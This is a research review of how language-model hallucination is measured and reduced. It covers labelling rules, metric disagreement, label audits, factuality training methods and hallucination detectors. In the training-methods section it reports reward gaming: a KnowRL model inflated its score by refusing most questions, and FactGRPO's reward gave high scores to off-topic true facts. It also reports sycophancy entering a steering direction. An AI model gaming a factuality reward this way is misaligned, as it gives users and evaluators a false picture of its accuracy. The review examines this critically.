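### Units and labels

Chen and colleagues had people label every sentence in TRIVIA+, their detection benchmark, as Supported, Contradicted, Not Mentioned or Supplementary (an aside that doesn't bear on the question). Each answer takes the strictest label given to any of its sentences. This common rule makes long answers fail more often. If 5% of sentences are unsupported and the errors fall at random, 5% of one-sentence answers fail and about 40% of ten-sentence answers fail.

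The rule for combining several people's votes matters too. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) uses two sets of news summaries, SummEval and QAGS-C. A SummEval summary counts as faithful only if all three experts gave it 5 out of 5 for consistency, while a QAGS-C sentence counts as faithful if two of three experts accept it. If each expert wrongly faulted 7% of good texts, independently of the others, requiring all three to approve would label 20% of good texts as hallucinated, but a majority vote would label only 1.4%.

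Most schemes also give every claim the same weight. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) collected 1,913 claims from models' answers to 85 questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. Only a quarter of the claims directly answered the question. All six models they tested as fact-checkers were less accurate on those claims than on the supporting details. Claude Sonnet 5 was the most accurate overall, with 74.6% to GPT-5.1's 74.1%, but on the claims that directly answered the question, it scored 67.0% and GPT-5.1 scored 70.7%.

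The same data show how much the verdict depends on which labels are allowed. Annotators found 929 claims supported, 250 refuted, and 559 that the evidence did not settle.

| Treatment of the 559 undecided claims | Share of claims counted as accurate |
|---|---|
| Accept them, since nothing contradicts them | 85.6% |
| Leave them out | 78.8% |
| Count them as unsupported | 53.5% |

FActScore and VeriScore follow the rule in the last row. Even the number of undecided claims depends on a convention. When only one of Niwa and colleagues' three annotators found evidence, that annotator's judgment prevailed.

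Graders also need a rule for answers that are nearly right. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions. Its grading instructions required numbers to match the key to the last significant figure, so a model that put the number of UN Volunteers in 2019 at 8,333 instead of 8,282 was marked wrong. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) revised the set and allowed a margin of about 1% for medium-sized numbers and 5% for very large ones. The change in grading raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions.

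### The evidence

A labeller who checks an answer against a document has to decide how much outside knowledge to use. Chen and colleagues let annotators look up general terms but not specific people, dates or events. Under this rule, if the article only mentions "Docter", an answer that calls him Pete Docter, the chief creative officer of Pixar, contains unsupported information even though it is correct.

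People disagree about when an article supports a summary. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a football article that calls a team "United" and a summary that calls it the "Red Devils". A reader who knows that both names refer to Manchester United would accept the summary, and one who doesn't might reject it.

Evidence also goes out of date. Niwa and colleagues judged that the answers to 46% of their questions could change, for example when a company or regulator changes its policy. They therefore recorded a date for each label, which none of the 14 earlier datasets they compared had fully done.

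When a language model checks the claims, its accuracy depends on whether it is given the evidence or has to find it. Niwa and colleagues tested six models, which had similar F1 scores, from 0.69 to 0.77, when given the exact passage that settled each claim. When the models had to find that passage among as many as ten web pages, the scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.71. Showing the models the original question and full answer raised the share of claims that one open model, LLM-jp-4, labelled as supported from 54% to 93%, although its instructions were to judge only the claim.

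### Refusals

*The Illusion of Progress* counts a refusal as a hallucination. Llama-3.1-8B refused 139 of the Natural Questions items when the prompt contained only the question, and 692 when it also contained five sample questions with answers. Under the paper's rule, adding the samples raised the hallucination rate from 57% to 71%. If only wrong answers are counted, the rate fell slightly, from 53% to 52%.

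How a benchmark scores refusals can also change how models rank. On SimpleQA Verified, Claude Opus 4 attempted 35.5% of the questions, while most of the other 12 models attempted over 90%. Haas and colleagues' main score is an F1 that combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on attempted questions. The table compares it with three other rules, including AA-Omniscience's, which subtracts wrong answers from correct ones.

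| Rule | Claude Opus 4's score | Rank among 13 models |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, as a share of all questions | 19.2% | 9th |
| F1 | 28.3 | 7th |
| Correct minus wrong | 2.9 | 4th |
| Correct answers, as a share of attempted questions | 54.1% | 2nd |

The right rank to use depends on what someone needs from the model. The last row matters most to someone who can look up whatever the model declines to answer, and the first row to someone who needs an answer every time.

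Some automatic metrics reward refusals even though no one decided they should. Kulkarni and colleagues found that Google's Gemma models often declined to answer. These refusals got low scores from a metric that measures similarity to the source text, but high scores from GPT-4 and a trained classifier.

### Labels from word overlap

Researchers who build detectors have often labelled answers with ROUGE, a family of measures designed for evaluating summaries. *The Illusion of Progress* examines one called ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the answer and the key, though not necessarily side by side. Dividing the length of that sequence by the length of the answer gives precision, and dividing it by the length of the key gives recall. ROUGE-L is the F1 of the two, and an answer that scores below 0.3 counts as a hallucination.

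Suppose the key is "1813" and the model answers, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." One of its 12 words matches, so the precision is 1/12 and the recall is 1. The score is 0.15, and the program labels this correct answer a hallucination. With a one-word key, a correct answer of n words scores 2/(n + 1), so any correct answer longer than five words fails. The wrong answer "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against the key "24 episodes" and passes.

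To test the labels, three people checked 200 of Mistral's answers to Natural Questions, with a kappa of 0.80 between them.

| | Precision | Recall | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.401 | 0.957 | 0.142 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.723 |

ROUGE caught nearly all the hallucinations, but most of the answers it flagged were correct. One passage in the paper describes ROUGE as precise but prone to missing hallucinations, which contradicts the table. The figures fit a sample with 70 hallucinations, of which each method caught 67. ROUGE would then have flagged 100 correct answers and the judge 24. These counts also match the last column if that column reports kappa.

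By the counts above, the two methods agreed on at least 70 of the 200 answers, although the paper says it chose the answers because the methods disagreed about them. If they had disagreed on every answer, exactly one would have caught each hallucination, and their recalls would add up to 1, which they don't. The sample still favours disputed cases, so the table doesn't show how often either method errs on ordinary answers.

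The researchers then tested detectors on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, with answers from Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They calculated each AUROC twice, once with labels from ROUGE and once with labels from GPT-4o-mini. The table gives the results for Mistral on Natural Questions.

| Detector | What it measures | AUROC, ROUGE labels | AUROC, judge's labels |
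|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | How improbable the model found its own words | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Eigenscore | Spread of the model's activations across repeated answers | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| eRank | Spread of the activations within an answer | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Semantic entropy | Differences in meaning among ten answers | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Answer length | Number of words or word fragments | 0.934 | 0.634 |

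Answer length's score fell the most, followed by perplexity's. The paper reports a 45.9% drop for perplexity, but this is relative to the score after the drop. Relative to the starting score, the drop is 31%.

With ROUGE labels, answer length beat every other detector, as the formula would predict. A detector that responds to length will look good when the labels depend on length, and Eigenscore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. eRank, which the researchers had themselves adapted as a new detector, looked promising until they changed the labels.

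Answer length still helped detect wrong answers under the judge's labels, because wrong answers tended to be longer, so any new detector should at least outperform it. When the prompt included five sample questions, the average length of ten answers had a mean AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral over the three datasets, compared with 0.732 for semantic entropy and 0.694 for Eigenscore. For Llama, average length scored 0.721, below both other methods.

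Some methods scored higher with the judge's labels than with ROUGE labels. With Llama, semantic entropy's average rose from 0.751 to 0.760, and perplexity's score also rose slightly. Scores fell most for one model, which gave long answers that ROUGE was poorly suited to label.

### Other automatic metrics

Metrics more elaborate than ROUGE also disagree with one another. Kulkarni and colleagues compared six kinds of metric, from word overlap to GPT-4 as a judge, on four datasets and 37 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. The metrics' rankings of the same answers were mostly only weakly correlated.

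They checked the metrics against existing labels on five subsets of the data. Guessing would score about 0.5. GPT-4 did best, averaging 0.74, but its scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.84. A combination of five metrics averaged 0.72, and an evaluator trained to check factual consistency averaged 0.50. The metrics used two different scales, so small differences between their scores mean little.

Agreement between metrics can be misleading. On two subsets, the replies that the consistency evaluator and a similarity metric judged correctly overlapped by over 80%, because both labelled every reply as a hallucination and most of the replies were hallucinations.

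Whether larger models seemed to hallucinate less also depended on the metric. They did when GPT-4 judged the answers, but some other metrics showed no clear improvement, and the similarity metric sometimes showed larger models doing worse.

### Errors written to order

Two of Kulkarni and colleagues' five subsets came from HaluEval, for which ChatGPT wrote false answers on request. Such labels are easy to produce because the researcher knows which answers ought to be false. But the model may not follow the instruction, and its supposedly correct answers may contain errors. Deliberate errors also differ from accidental ones. When Chen and colleagues plotted HaluEval's answers by their language, the false ones were separate from the true ones. In RAGTruth and TRIVIA+, where the errors arose naturally, true and false answers were mixed together.

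The difference reverses the order of the detectors. The table gives F1 scores.

| Detector | HaluEval (written to order) | RAGTruth (natural) | TRIVIA+ (natural) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on each dataset | 0.996 | 0.671 | 0.663 |
| SelfCheckGPT, using Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.869 | 0.346 | 0.675 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 as judge | 0.825 | 0.617 | 0.694 |

On HaluEval the trained classifier was nearly perfect and the judge came last. On TRIVIA+ the judge came first and the classifier last.

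Part of the drop in F1 comes from differences in error rate and dataset size, rather than from how natural the errors are. Half of HaluEval's answers are false, compared with about a third in the other two sets, and F1 tends to be lower when errors are rarer. HaluEval also has 20,000 examples, against 989 in RAGTruth and 3,224 in TRIVIA+, so the classifier had more to learn from. But AUROC, which doesn't depend on how common errors are, also fell, from 0.999 on HaluEval to 0.871 on RAGTruth and 0.777 on TRIVIA+.

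To find more hallucinations for TRIVIA+, Chen and colleagues kept questions on which one model's answer shared very few words with the answer key, as measured by ROUGE, so the dataset is not a random sample of natural errors. They checked whether this made detection easier and found AUROC differed by at most 0.05 between answers with more and less overlap.

### How often people get it wrong

Human labels are the usual standard for judging automatic ones, but they contain many errors when the material is difficult. Chen and colleagues trained 18 fluent English speakers in two rounds and then measured their accuracy. A single annotator was right about 77% of the time, and two who agreed were right 89% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to more than two people, was 0.46 among three annotators. The documents averaged 9,300 characters, and the longest had 94,000.

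Chen and colleagues dealt with this by collecting more votes. In the first round, two people labelled each sentence, two more joined if they disagreed, and another two if there was still no clear majority. For the rest of the data, the researchers dropped the weakest annotators and used three people per answer.

Experts' labels can also be wrong. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in long AI-written research reports about the specialists' own fields. Among these claims, the researchers hid some with known answers, four out of five of which contained a planted error. The specialists labelled 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Even if they misjudged every true claim in that set, they also mislabelled about a quarter of the planted errors.

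The specialists did much better as reviewers, deciding disputes after AI checkers challenged the existing labels and supplied evidence. After four rounds, accuracy on the hidden claims reached 90.9%. The checkers improved from round to round, so the gain came from better evidence as well as better use of the specialists' time. Planted errors may also be easier for a program to find than natural ones.

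Replacing human labellers entirely with a language model can inflate a detector's score. Chen and colleagues had a commercial model label TRIVIA+, and it was right 74.9% of the time. They then used these labels to grade a detector, Claude Sonnet 3.5 with three sample errors in its prompt. Its F1 was 0.929, compared with 0.692 against the human labels, probably because the labeller and the detector made many of the same mistakes, which then counted as successes. Random mistakes lowered the score instead, with F1 falling to 0.613 when the researchers flipped 15% of the human labels at random.

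### Correcting the labels

Several groups have corrected existing test sets. Seo and colleagues drew 1,749 items from 14 fact-checking datasets, used language models to find doubtful-looking labels, and then inspected 344 items themselves. They judged 117 items (6.7% of the total) to be mislabelled and 159 (9.1%) to be ambiguous. Two annotators initially agreed on only 52.4% of the inspected items.

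After the labeling errors were corrected and the ambiguous items removed, MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact-checking, fell from second to fifth among nine models, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed first. Eleven of the 14 datasets came from the LLM-AggreFact collection. *Verify with Caution* (2025), an audit of automatic metrics, also used this collection and assumed that its labels were highly accurate.

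Atasoy and colleagues compared the labels in SummEval and QAGS-C with the verdicts of GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Two people then reviewed cases where the label and the two models did not all agree, covering all 41 in QAGS-C and the first 100 of 242 in SummEval. When both models contradicted the original label, the reviewers sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases in QAGS-C and 55 of 63 in SummEval. With the revised labels, Gemini's accuracy on QAGS-C rose from 87.7% to 96.2%.

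This is weaker evidence against the old labels than it looks. The two people had co-written the study, had no previous experience with the datasets, and could see the models' reasons. If they still disagreed after discussion, a majority vote settled the label, with each model's answer counted as one vote. When both models' answers went against the original label, one human vote against it was therefore enough to overturn it.

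Both studies also reviewed only items where at least one model had disagreed with the label, so they would have missed any wrong label that all the models agreed with. Corrections made this way tend to raise the models' scores, even when the reviewers are impartial.

Haas and colleagues revised SimpleQA by removing near-duplicates (119 questions asked when various Colombian municipalities were founded), balancing the subjects, and checking the answer key against several sources. Removing or correcting faulty items and accepting numerical answers within a margin raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 54.0 to 58.4. The researchers then discarded easier questions, which lowered the score to 55.6.

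The revision barely changed the ranking of the 13 models, with only two pairs changing places. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored significantly lower on the revised set, but this may be because, when choosing hard questions, the researchers preferred those that GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had all answered wrongly.

### When the ranking survives

*OpenFActScore* provides the best evidence that a ranking can stay the same when the labeller changes. It replaced the commercial models in the FActScore procedure with open ones, using Olmo to extract claims and Gemma to check them. The scores of ten models fell, from 73.1% to 50.1% for GPT-4 and from 17.3% to 9.2% for StableLM 7B, but their ranking did not change. The correlation with the original scores was above 0.99.

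Models this far apart should keep their order under any sensible scorer, but the order of the closest pair, ChatGPT and GPT-4, changed with the scorer. A second version of the original scorer put ChatGPT slightly ahead, by 60.4% to 59.9%, whereas *OpenFActScore* put GPT-4 ahead by 3.6 points.

The paper also had four open models check the human-corrected claims from the 2023 biographies, which shows the effect of the checker alone.

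| Checker | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI | Gap between highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% | 29.0 points |
| Gemma | 48.8% | 60.0% | 67.3% | 18.5 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 45.3% | 56.7% | 62.5% | 17.2 points |
| Olmo | 67.1% | 78.4% | 82.4% | 15.3 points |
| Qwen | 42.8% | 49.7% | 52.6% | 9.8 points |

All four automatic checkers ranked the three systems in the same order, but PerplexityAI's score ranged from 53% to 82% depending on the checker. The checkers also found smaller differences between the systems than people did, so they could miss a small real improvement.

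A labeller that is equally too strict or too lenient with every model doesn't change how the models rank on truthfulness. The ranking can change when labelling errors depend on something that differs between models, such as how long their answers are or how often they decline to answer. Training a model to be more truthful can change both.

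## Do training methods that reduce false claims work outside their own tests?

A common way to make a language model more factual is to train it on its own graded answers. The model answers each training question several times, and an automatic scorer such as FActScore or VeriScore grades them. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones.

Some methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), collect all the answers before training starts. DPO pairs a better answer with a worse one and raises the probability of the better one relative to the other. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers throughout training, and each answer gets a reward. GRPO, a popular version, compares each answer's reward with the average for the same question. If four answers get 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the average is 0.6, so training makes the first answer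 more likely and the last two less likely.

A higher score on the measure used in training is weak evidence that a model has become more truthful, because the model can also raise that score by writing less, refusing more often or changing the subject.

### What the original papers tested

In October 2026, Amatya, Setty and colleagues published *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, which compares five of these methods. They call the method in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* FactGRPO. The table shows where each method's developers reported their results.

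| Method | Biographies | TruthfulQA | Other tests of factuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Yes | Yes | Alpaca-Fact, FAVA |
| FactAlign | Yes | No | LongFact |
| KnowRL | No | Yes | SimpleQA and a Chinese counterpart, GPQA |
| FactGRPO | Yes | No | LongFact, FAVA, Alpaca-Fact, FactBench, FACTORY |
| FAITH | No | No | TriviaQA, SciQ, Natural Questions, WebQuestions |

Alpaca-Fact consists of the fact-seeking requests in a general chatbot test, and FAVA's questions call for long answers on many subjects.

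Four more papers include biographies among their tests: *Beyond Under-Alignment* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2024), *Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) and *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026). In total, seven of nine training papers test on biographies, and eight test on biographies or TruthfulQA. These nine are not a random sample, and most of them also used other tests. A bigger obstacle to comparing the five methods in the table is that their papers have no test set or starting model in common.

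### Rebuilding five methods

Amatya and colleagues first rebuilt each method in its original setup, using the released code, data and trained models where they existed. They could not fully reproduce any of the five.

| Method | Measure | Published | Rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Biography FActScore, gain over ordinary training | +5.6 | +2.6 |
| FLAME | How often a judge preferred it to ordinary training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
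| FactAlign | F1 on LongFact, change after retraining | +24.8 | −2.6 |
| KnowRL | Accuracy on attempted SimpleQA questions | 1.9% to 4.6% | 2.0% to 5.7% |
| FactGRPO | Factual precision on biographies | 25.9% to 47.1% | 35.8% to 36.9% |
| FAITH | Average precision gain, without its search stage | +1.2 | +0.3 |

Some of these failures have ordinary explanations. The retrained FactAlign lacked the general-purpose data that its developers had mixed in, and the developers' own version also lost its gain when they left that data out. However, the model they released beat its starting model by 2.7 points.

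KnowRL's released model reproduced the published gain, but mainly by refusing to answer. KnowRL's score counts only the questions the model attempts. On 500 SimpleQA questions, refusals rose from 10% to 93% and correct answers fell from nine to two. The score still rose, from 2.0% (nine of 449 attempts) to 5.7% (two of 35).

The reward helps explain this. A correct answer earns 2 points, a refusal earns 1, and a wrong answer loses 1. If the model has a probability p of being right, an attempt earns 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 points on average, which is more than a refusal earns only if p is above two-thirds. Refusing may be sensible on questions this hard, but a rise from 2.0% to 5.7% gives the impression that the model answers more of them correctly.

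### One model and four common tests

Amatya and colleagues then applied all five methods to the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested the resulting models on 1,000 SimpleQA questions, all 817 TruthfulQA questions, 495 biographies and 253 Alpaca-Fact requests. The F1 scores below are VeriScore's F1@K, counting only claims relevant to the request.

| | SimpleQA, correct | TruthfulQA, correct | Biography precision | Supported claims per biography | Biography F1 | Alpaca-Fact F1 |
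|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 3.4% | 41.6% | 35.1% | 12.0 | 0.325 | 0.500 |
| FLAME | 3.2% | 42.4% | 33.8% | 10.6 | 0.324 | 0.492 |
| FactAlign | 3.2% | 43.5% | 34.3% | 11.7 | 0.326 | 0.478 |
| KnowRL | 3.2% | 40.3% | 28.1% | 11.3 | 0.291 | 0.500 |
| FactGRPO | 5.2% | 23.1% | 34.2% | 10.1 | 0.342 | 0.489 |
| FAITH | 4.9% | 17.0% | 37.4% | 0.4 | 0.036 | 0.012 |

Only two improvements were statistically significant, and both were on biographies. The first was in FAITH's precision after irrelevant claims were removed, which was 37.2%, compared with 28.3% for the untrained model. This improvement is an artefact of very short answers. FAITH's first stage trains the model on the answer keys of trivia datasets, and the model's average biography shrank from 274 words to 3. A one-word biography such as "politician" makes a single claim, which is much easier to get right than thirty.

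The second was FactGRPO's gain of 0.017 in F1. K, the number of supported claims needed for full recall, was 20 for biographies. When the researchers raised it to 23, the gain was no longer significant.

FactGRPO's reward also has a weakness. In the published configuration, an answer in the required format earns

reward = F / (T + 1) + 0.1 if an LLM judge prefers it to the untrained model's answer

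where F is the number of supported claims and T is the number of all claims. An answer with 14 true claims about gardening earns 14/15, or 0.93, whatever the question was. An answer about the right person with 5 of its 10 claims supported earns 0.45, or 0.55 if the judge prefers it. In an early run without the judge, one model was asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez. It replied that it had no information, described what garden designers do, and scored 0.93 for factuality.

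For every method that gave long answers, at least 36% of the biographies contained true but irrelevant claims. It is less clear whether FactGRPO's training made this worse. Removing such claims lowered the precision of its biographies by 4 points, compared with 7 for the untrained model. On Alpaca-Fact, the drops were 15 points for FactGRPO and 13 for the untrained model.

### How much the measurements move

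Changes in scoring often affected the results more than the training did. Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on Alpaca-Fact for the methods that produced long answers. Checking biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of the web lowered precision by about 20 points, because Wikipedia supported only about two-fifths of the claims that the web supported.

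The Wikipedia check also changed the order of the methods. FLAME and FactGRPO scored slightly below the untrained model with web evidence but above it with Wikipedia, where FactGRPO's lead was significant. The finding that no method clearly helps therefore depends partly on the choice of evidence.

When the scorer processed the same answers twice, it extracted identical lists of claims less than half the time.

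Two of the researchers also labelled the same 300 claims by hand, without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. They agreed on 78% of the 261 claims that both had judged against the web evidence, with a kappa of 0.50. Where they agreed with each other, their labels matched 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. VeriScore therefore probably underestimates precision, and a method that taught a model true but hard-to-verify facts would get too little credit.

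### How strong is the negative result?

In the common tests, light training with these methods did little for one small model. Amatya and colleagues adjusted only a small set of added weights. They trained the model once with each method, so they could not measure how much results vary from run to run. FLAME normally trains a model on its own answers, but here the answers came from an older, larger model. Only one of the five original teams had replied to questions about gaps between its paper and its code.

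FactGRPO was at the largest disadvantage when its original set-up was rebuilt, because it was trained for 400 steps instead of about 3,700. With about a tenth of the training, it achieved about a twentieth of the published precision gain on biographies and a seventh of the gain on Alpaca-Fact. Gains from reinforcement learning may not grow steadily with training, so these results neither confirm nor refute the original result.

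Running the original teams' trained models on the common tests would give a cleaner comparison, but only two of the five teams, FactAlign's and KnowRL's, have clearly released their models.

### Gains across six datasets

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* reports much larger improvements from the same starting model after the full training. The model learned to reason before answering by training on synthetic questions modelled on real chatbot requests and LongFact prompts.

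| Test | Precision before | Precision after | Supported claims before | Supported claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 60.0% | 79.4% | 36.8 | 37.2 |
| FAVA | 48.3% | 70.3% | 30.7 | 30.8 |
| Alpaca-Fact | 60.2% | 79.7% | 30.7 | 36.9 |
| Biographies | 25.9% | 47.1% | 10.3 | 14.8 |
| FACTORY, hard prompts | 22.2% | 54.8% | 7.8 | 20.2 |
| FactBench, hard prompts | 53.3% | 77.1% | 28.3 | 34.3 |
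| *Average* | 45.0% | 68.1% | 23.5 | 29.0 |

Precision rose by at least 19 points on every test, and the number of supported claims did not fall on any of them, so shorter answers can't explain the gains. The developers knew that irrelevant facts could inflate the reward. When they trained without the judge, precision rose to 69.7%, but GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's only 43.5% of the time. Including the judge raised that share to 54.4% and lowered precision by less than 2 points.

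The main weakness is that all six tests use VeriScore, which also supplied the training reward. The developers ran VeriScore with different language models in training and testing, which reduces the risk that the trained model learned one checker's quirks. But they did no human checking, because of the cost.

Luo and colleagues provide a partial independent check. They trained four models with the VeriScore reward and with the reward from *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. The latter reward is 1 if a checker finds no contradiction between the whole answer and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. The table shows average F1 scores on five of the same six test sets, all but LongFact.

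| Model | Before training | VeriScore reward | All-or-nothing reward | Luo and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 | 73.1 |

Both rewards raised Llama's scores on all five tests, which supports the original finding, but the two smaller Qwen models gained almost nothing. Luo and colleagues' own method trains a model to mark each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable and to base its answer on the reliable steps. It improved every model on every test, although the comparison may favor it because researchers have less reason to tune a rival's method than their own.

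The Qwen results conflict with those of Chen, Asai and colleagues, who developed the all-or-nothing reward. They trained Qwen3-8B on real chatbot requests and report that its rate of false claims fell by 39.3% on biographies and another long-answer test. The number of correct claims barely changed, so F1 should have risen, but Luo and colleagues found almost no change in F1 for the same model. Differences in training data, tuning or scoring could explain the conflict.

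Training with the all-or-nothing reward made the model answer "I don't know" more often on short questions. Wrong answers fell by 44.4% on PopQA and 21.7% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. General chat quality dropped by 1.4%, compared with 22.8% with the VeriScore reward.

### Training on one kind of question and testing on another

Yuan and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether training on biographies helps on other tasks. They trained two models on biographies of famous people, using five preference-training algorithms. One of the other tasks used questions with false premises, such as why Einstein won the 1922 Nobel Prize in Physics (it was the 1921 prize). The table shows the results for DPO, with FActScore for the long answers and accuracy for the rest.

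| | Biographies | FAVA | False premises | Short questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, before | 82.1% | 60.4% | 23.0% | 68.1% |
| Llama-2-7B, after | 87.4% | 62.4% | 36.2% | 65.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, before | 86.4% | 69.1% | 82.9% | 74.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, after | 91.9% | 72.3% | 56.0% | 70.2% |

FAVA scores rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and algorithm. The average gain across all ten was 1.7 points, about half the average gain on biographies. Some of the benefit may therefore carry over to other long answers, though the test used only 100 FAVA prompts and 44 biographies. Accuracy on short questions, however, fell in all ten combinations.

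Yuan and colleagues conclude that the training changed the models too little outside biographies. In Llama-2, it altered word choices about a third as often on FAVA as on biographies. That could explain the small gains on FAVA, but not Llama-3's 27-point fall on false premises, which their analysis did not cover.

Gu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on questions about many topics and tested it on biographies. Their method, Mask-DPO, trains on pairs of answers. It ignores false sentences in the better answer and true sentences in the worse one, so that training doesn't reward errors or punish correct statements. The biography score rose from 30.3% to 39.4%. False claims per biography fell from 31.6 to 15.2, but correct claims also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2. An older method, FactTune, reached 38.0% in the same study, with 15.9 correct claims per biography.

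On new questions of the kind used in training, the score rose by 28 points when measured by the program that had graded the training data, but by only 6 when measured by FActScore. The FActScore gain on biographies was 9 points. Much of the apparent advantage on questions like those in training therefore came from the grader. Gu and colleagues also found that adding topics to the training data helped more than adding questions about the same topics.

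### Steering and decoding methods

Some methods change how a model produces an answer without changing its weights. DoLa compares the word probabilities at the model's final layer with those at an earlier layer, and favours words whose probability has risen most. The DoLa paper reported large gains on TruthfulQA, but only for the first generation of Llama models.

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested DoLa on ten models and found a scoring error in the original work. One TruthfulQA measure is the share of probability that a model gives to the correct options. On this measure, DoLa was reported to raise Llama 1's score from 0.41 to 0.64, but the corrected figure was 0.52. Pythia also improved, from 0.37 to 0.52, but its accuracy on FACTOR, a test based on news text, fell from 51% to 48%. None of the other eight models gained more than 0.01 on the TruthfulQA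 measure, and two Qwen models got worse.

DoLa did little for long answers either. *Integrative Decoding* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tested it with six models on TruthfulQA, biographies of computer scientists and LongFact, and no main score changed by more than 1.6 points. Another method, self-reflection, has a model combine the facts from several of its own answers into a new one. It helped five of the six models on TruthfulQA, but on LongFact it lowered the F1 scores of five models by 12 to 26 points, mostly because their answers left out many facts.

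Cheng and colleagues' own method improved all six models on all three tests, by 4 to 11 points on TruthfulQA, 1 to 15 on biographies and 2 to 9 on LongFact. The method shows the model several of its earlier answers, one at a time, and chooses each new word by combining the resulting predictions. In their speed test, it took about 11 times as long as usual to generate each word.

Newer work still relies on TruthfulQA. Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026), in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, report that new ways of choosing DoLa's earlier layer consistently beat the original on that test. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) uses the same test for a steering method, which changes a model's activations as it generates text. The method raised Llama-3-8B's combined score for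 truthfulness and informativeness by about 17%.

Steering learned from TruthfulQA can help on other short questions. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) applied it to multiple-choice versions of Natural Questions and TriviaQA, where it beat both the unmodified model and an earlier steering method. *Distributional Surgery for Language Model Activations* (2025) used the same two datasets for its transfer test, so neither transfer test covers long answers.

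A steering direction meant to work for all kinds of truth can make a model less truthful. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compared directions learned from single kinds of statement with one shared across kinds, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and questions from SimpleQA Verified. Most of the specialized directions made the model more truthful, but the shared one made it less so. The researchers attribute this to the shared direction mixing factual accuracy with sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

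## Do hallucination detectors work on kinds of text they were not built on?

Models still make many false claims after training, so developers also build detectors to catch them. A detector usually does best on data like its training data. On other kinds of text, some detectors do no better than guessing, while others lose little accuracy. Combining several tasks in one score has also made some detectors look better than they are.

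### Four kinds of detector

A trained text classifier is a language model, usually a small one, that has learned from labelled answers which words or sentences to flag. LettuceDetect, for example, was trained on RAGTruth, a dataset of answers based on supplied documents, in which people marked the unsupported words. Such classifiers are fast, but they may miss errors unlike those in their training data.

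A prompted language model is a general-purpose model that receives the evidence, the answer and an instruction to quote anything the evidence doesn't support. It needs no special training, though a large one costs more to run.

Uncertainty methods ask a model the same question several times and treat disagreement as a warning. Semantic entropy sorts the answers into groups with the same meaning and calculates

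H = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of answers in each group. Ten answers that agree give 0, an even split between two meanings gives 0.69, and ten different meanings give 2.30. These methods need no labelled examples, but they miss errors that a model repeats consistently. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) tested a range of detectors on questions whose subject and answer often occur together. The stronger this association, the more consistent the model's wrong answers were and the worse every detector did. Most were barely better than guessing where the association was strongest.

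Probes are small classifiers trained on a model's activations, so they can use signs of error that don't show in the text. SAPLMA, an early example, predicts whether a statement is true. But a probe can also rely on a text's subject, format or length.

### How mixing tasks raises a score

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, examined detectors that use a model's internal signals. The leading one, ReDeEP, flags an answer as suspicious if the model attends weakly to the supplied document and the model's stored knowledge strongly influences the answer's wording.

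ReDeEP reported a single score for all of RAGTruth, which contains 17,790 answers to three kinds of prompt. Some prompts ask everyday questions and supply web passages, some ask for a summary of a news story, and the rest ask for a description of a business from structured data (labelled fields such as its address and opening hours). In one example, the data recorded that a restaurant had no Wi-Fi, but Llama-2 7B wrote that it offered free Wi-Fi.

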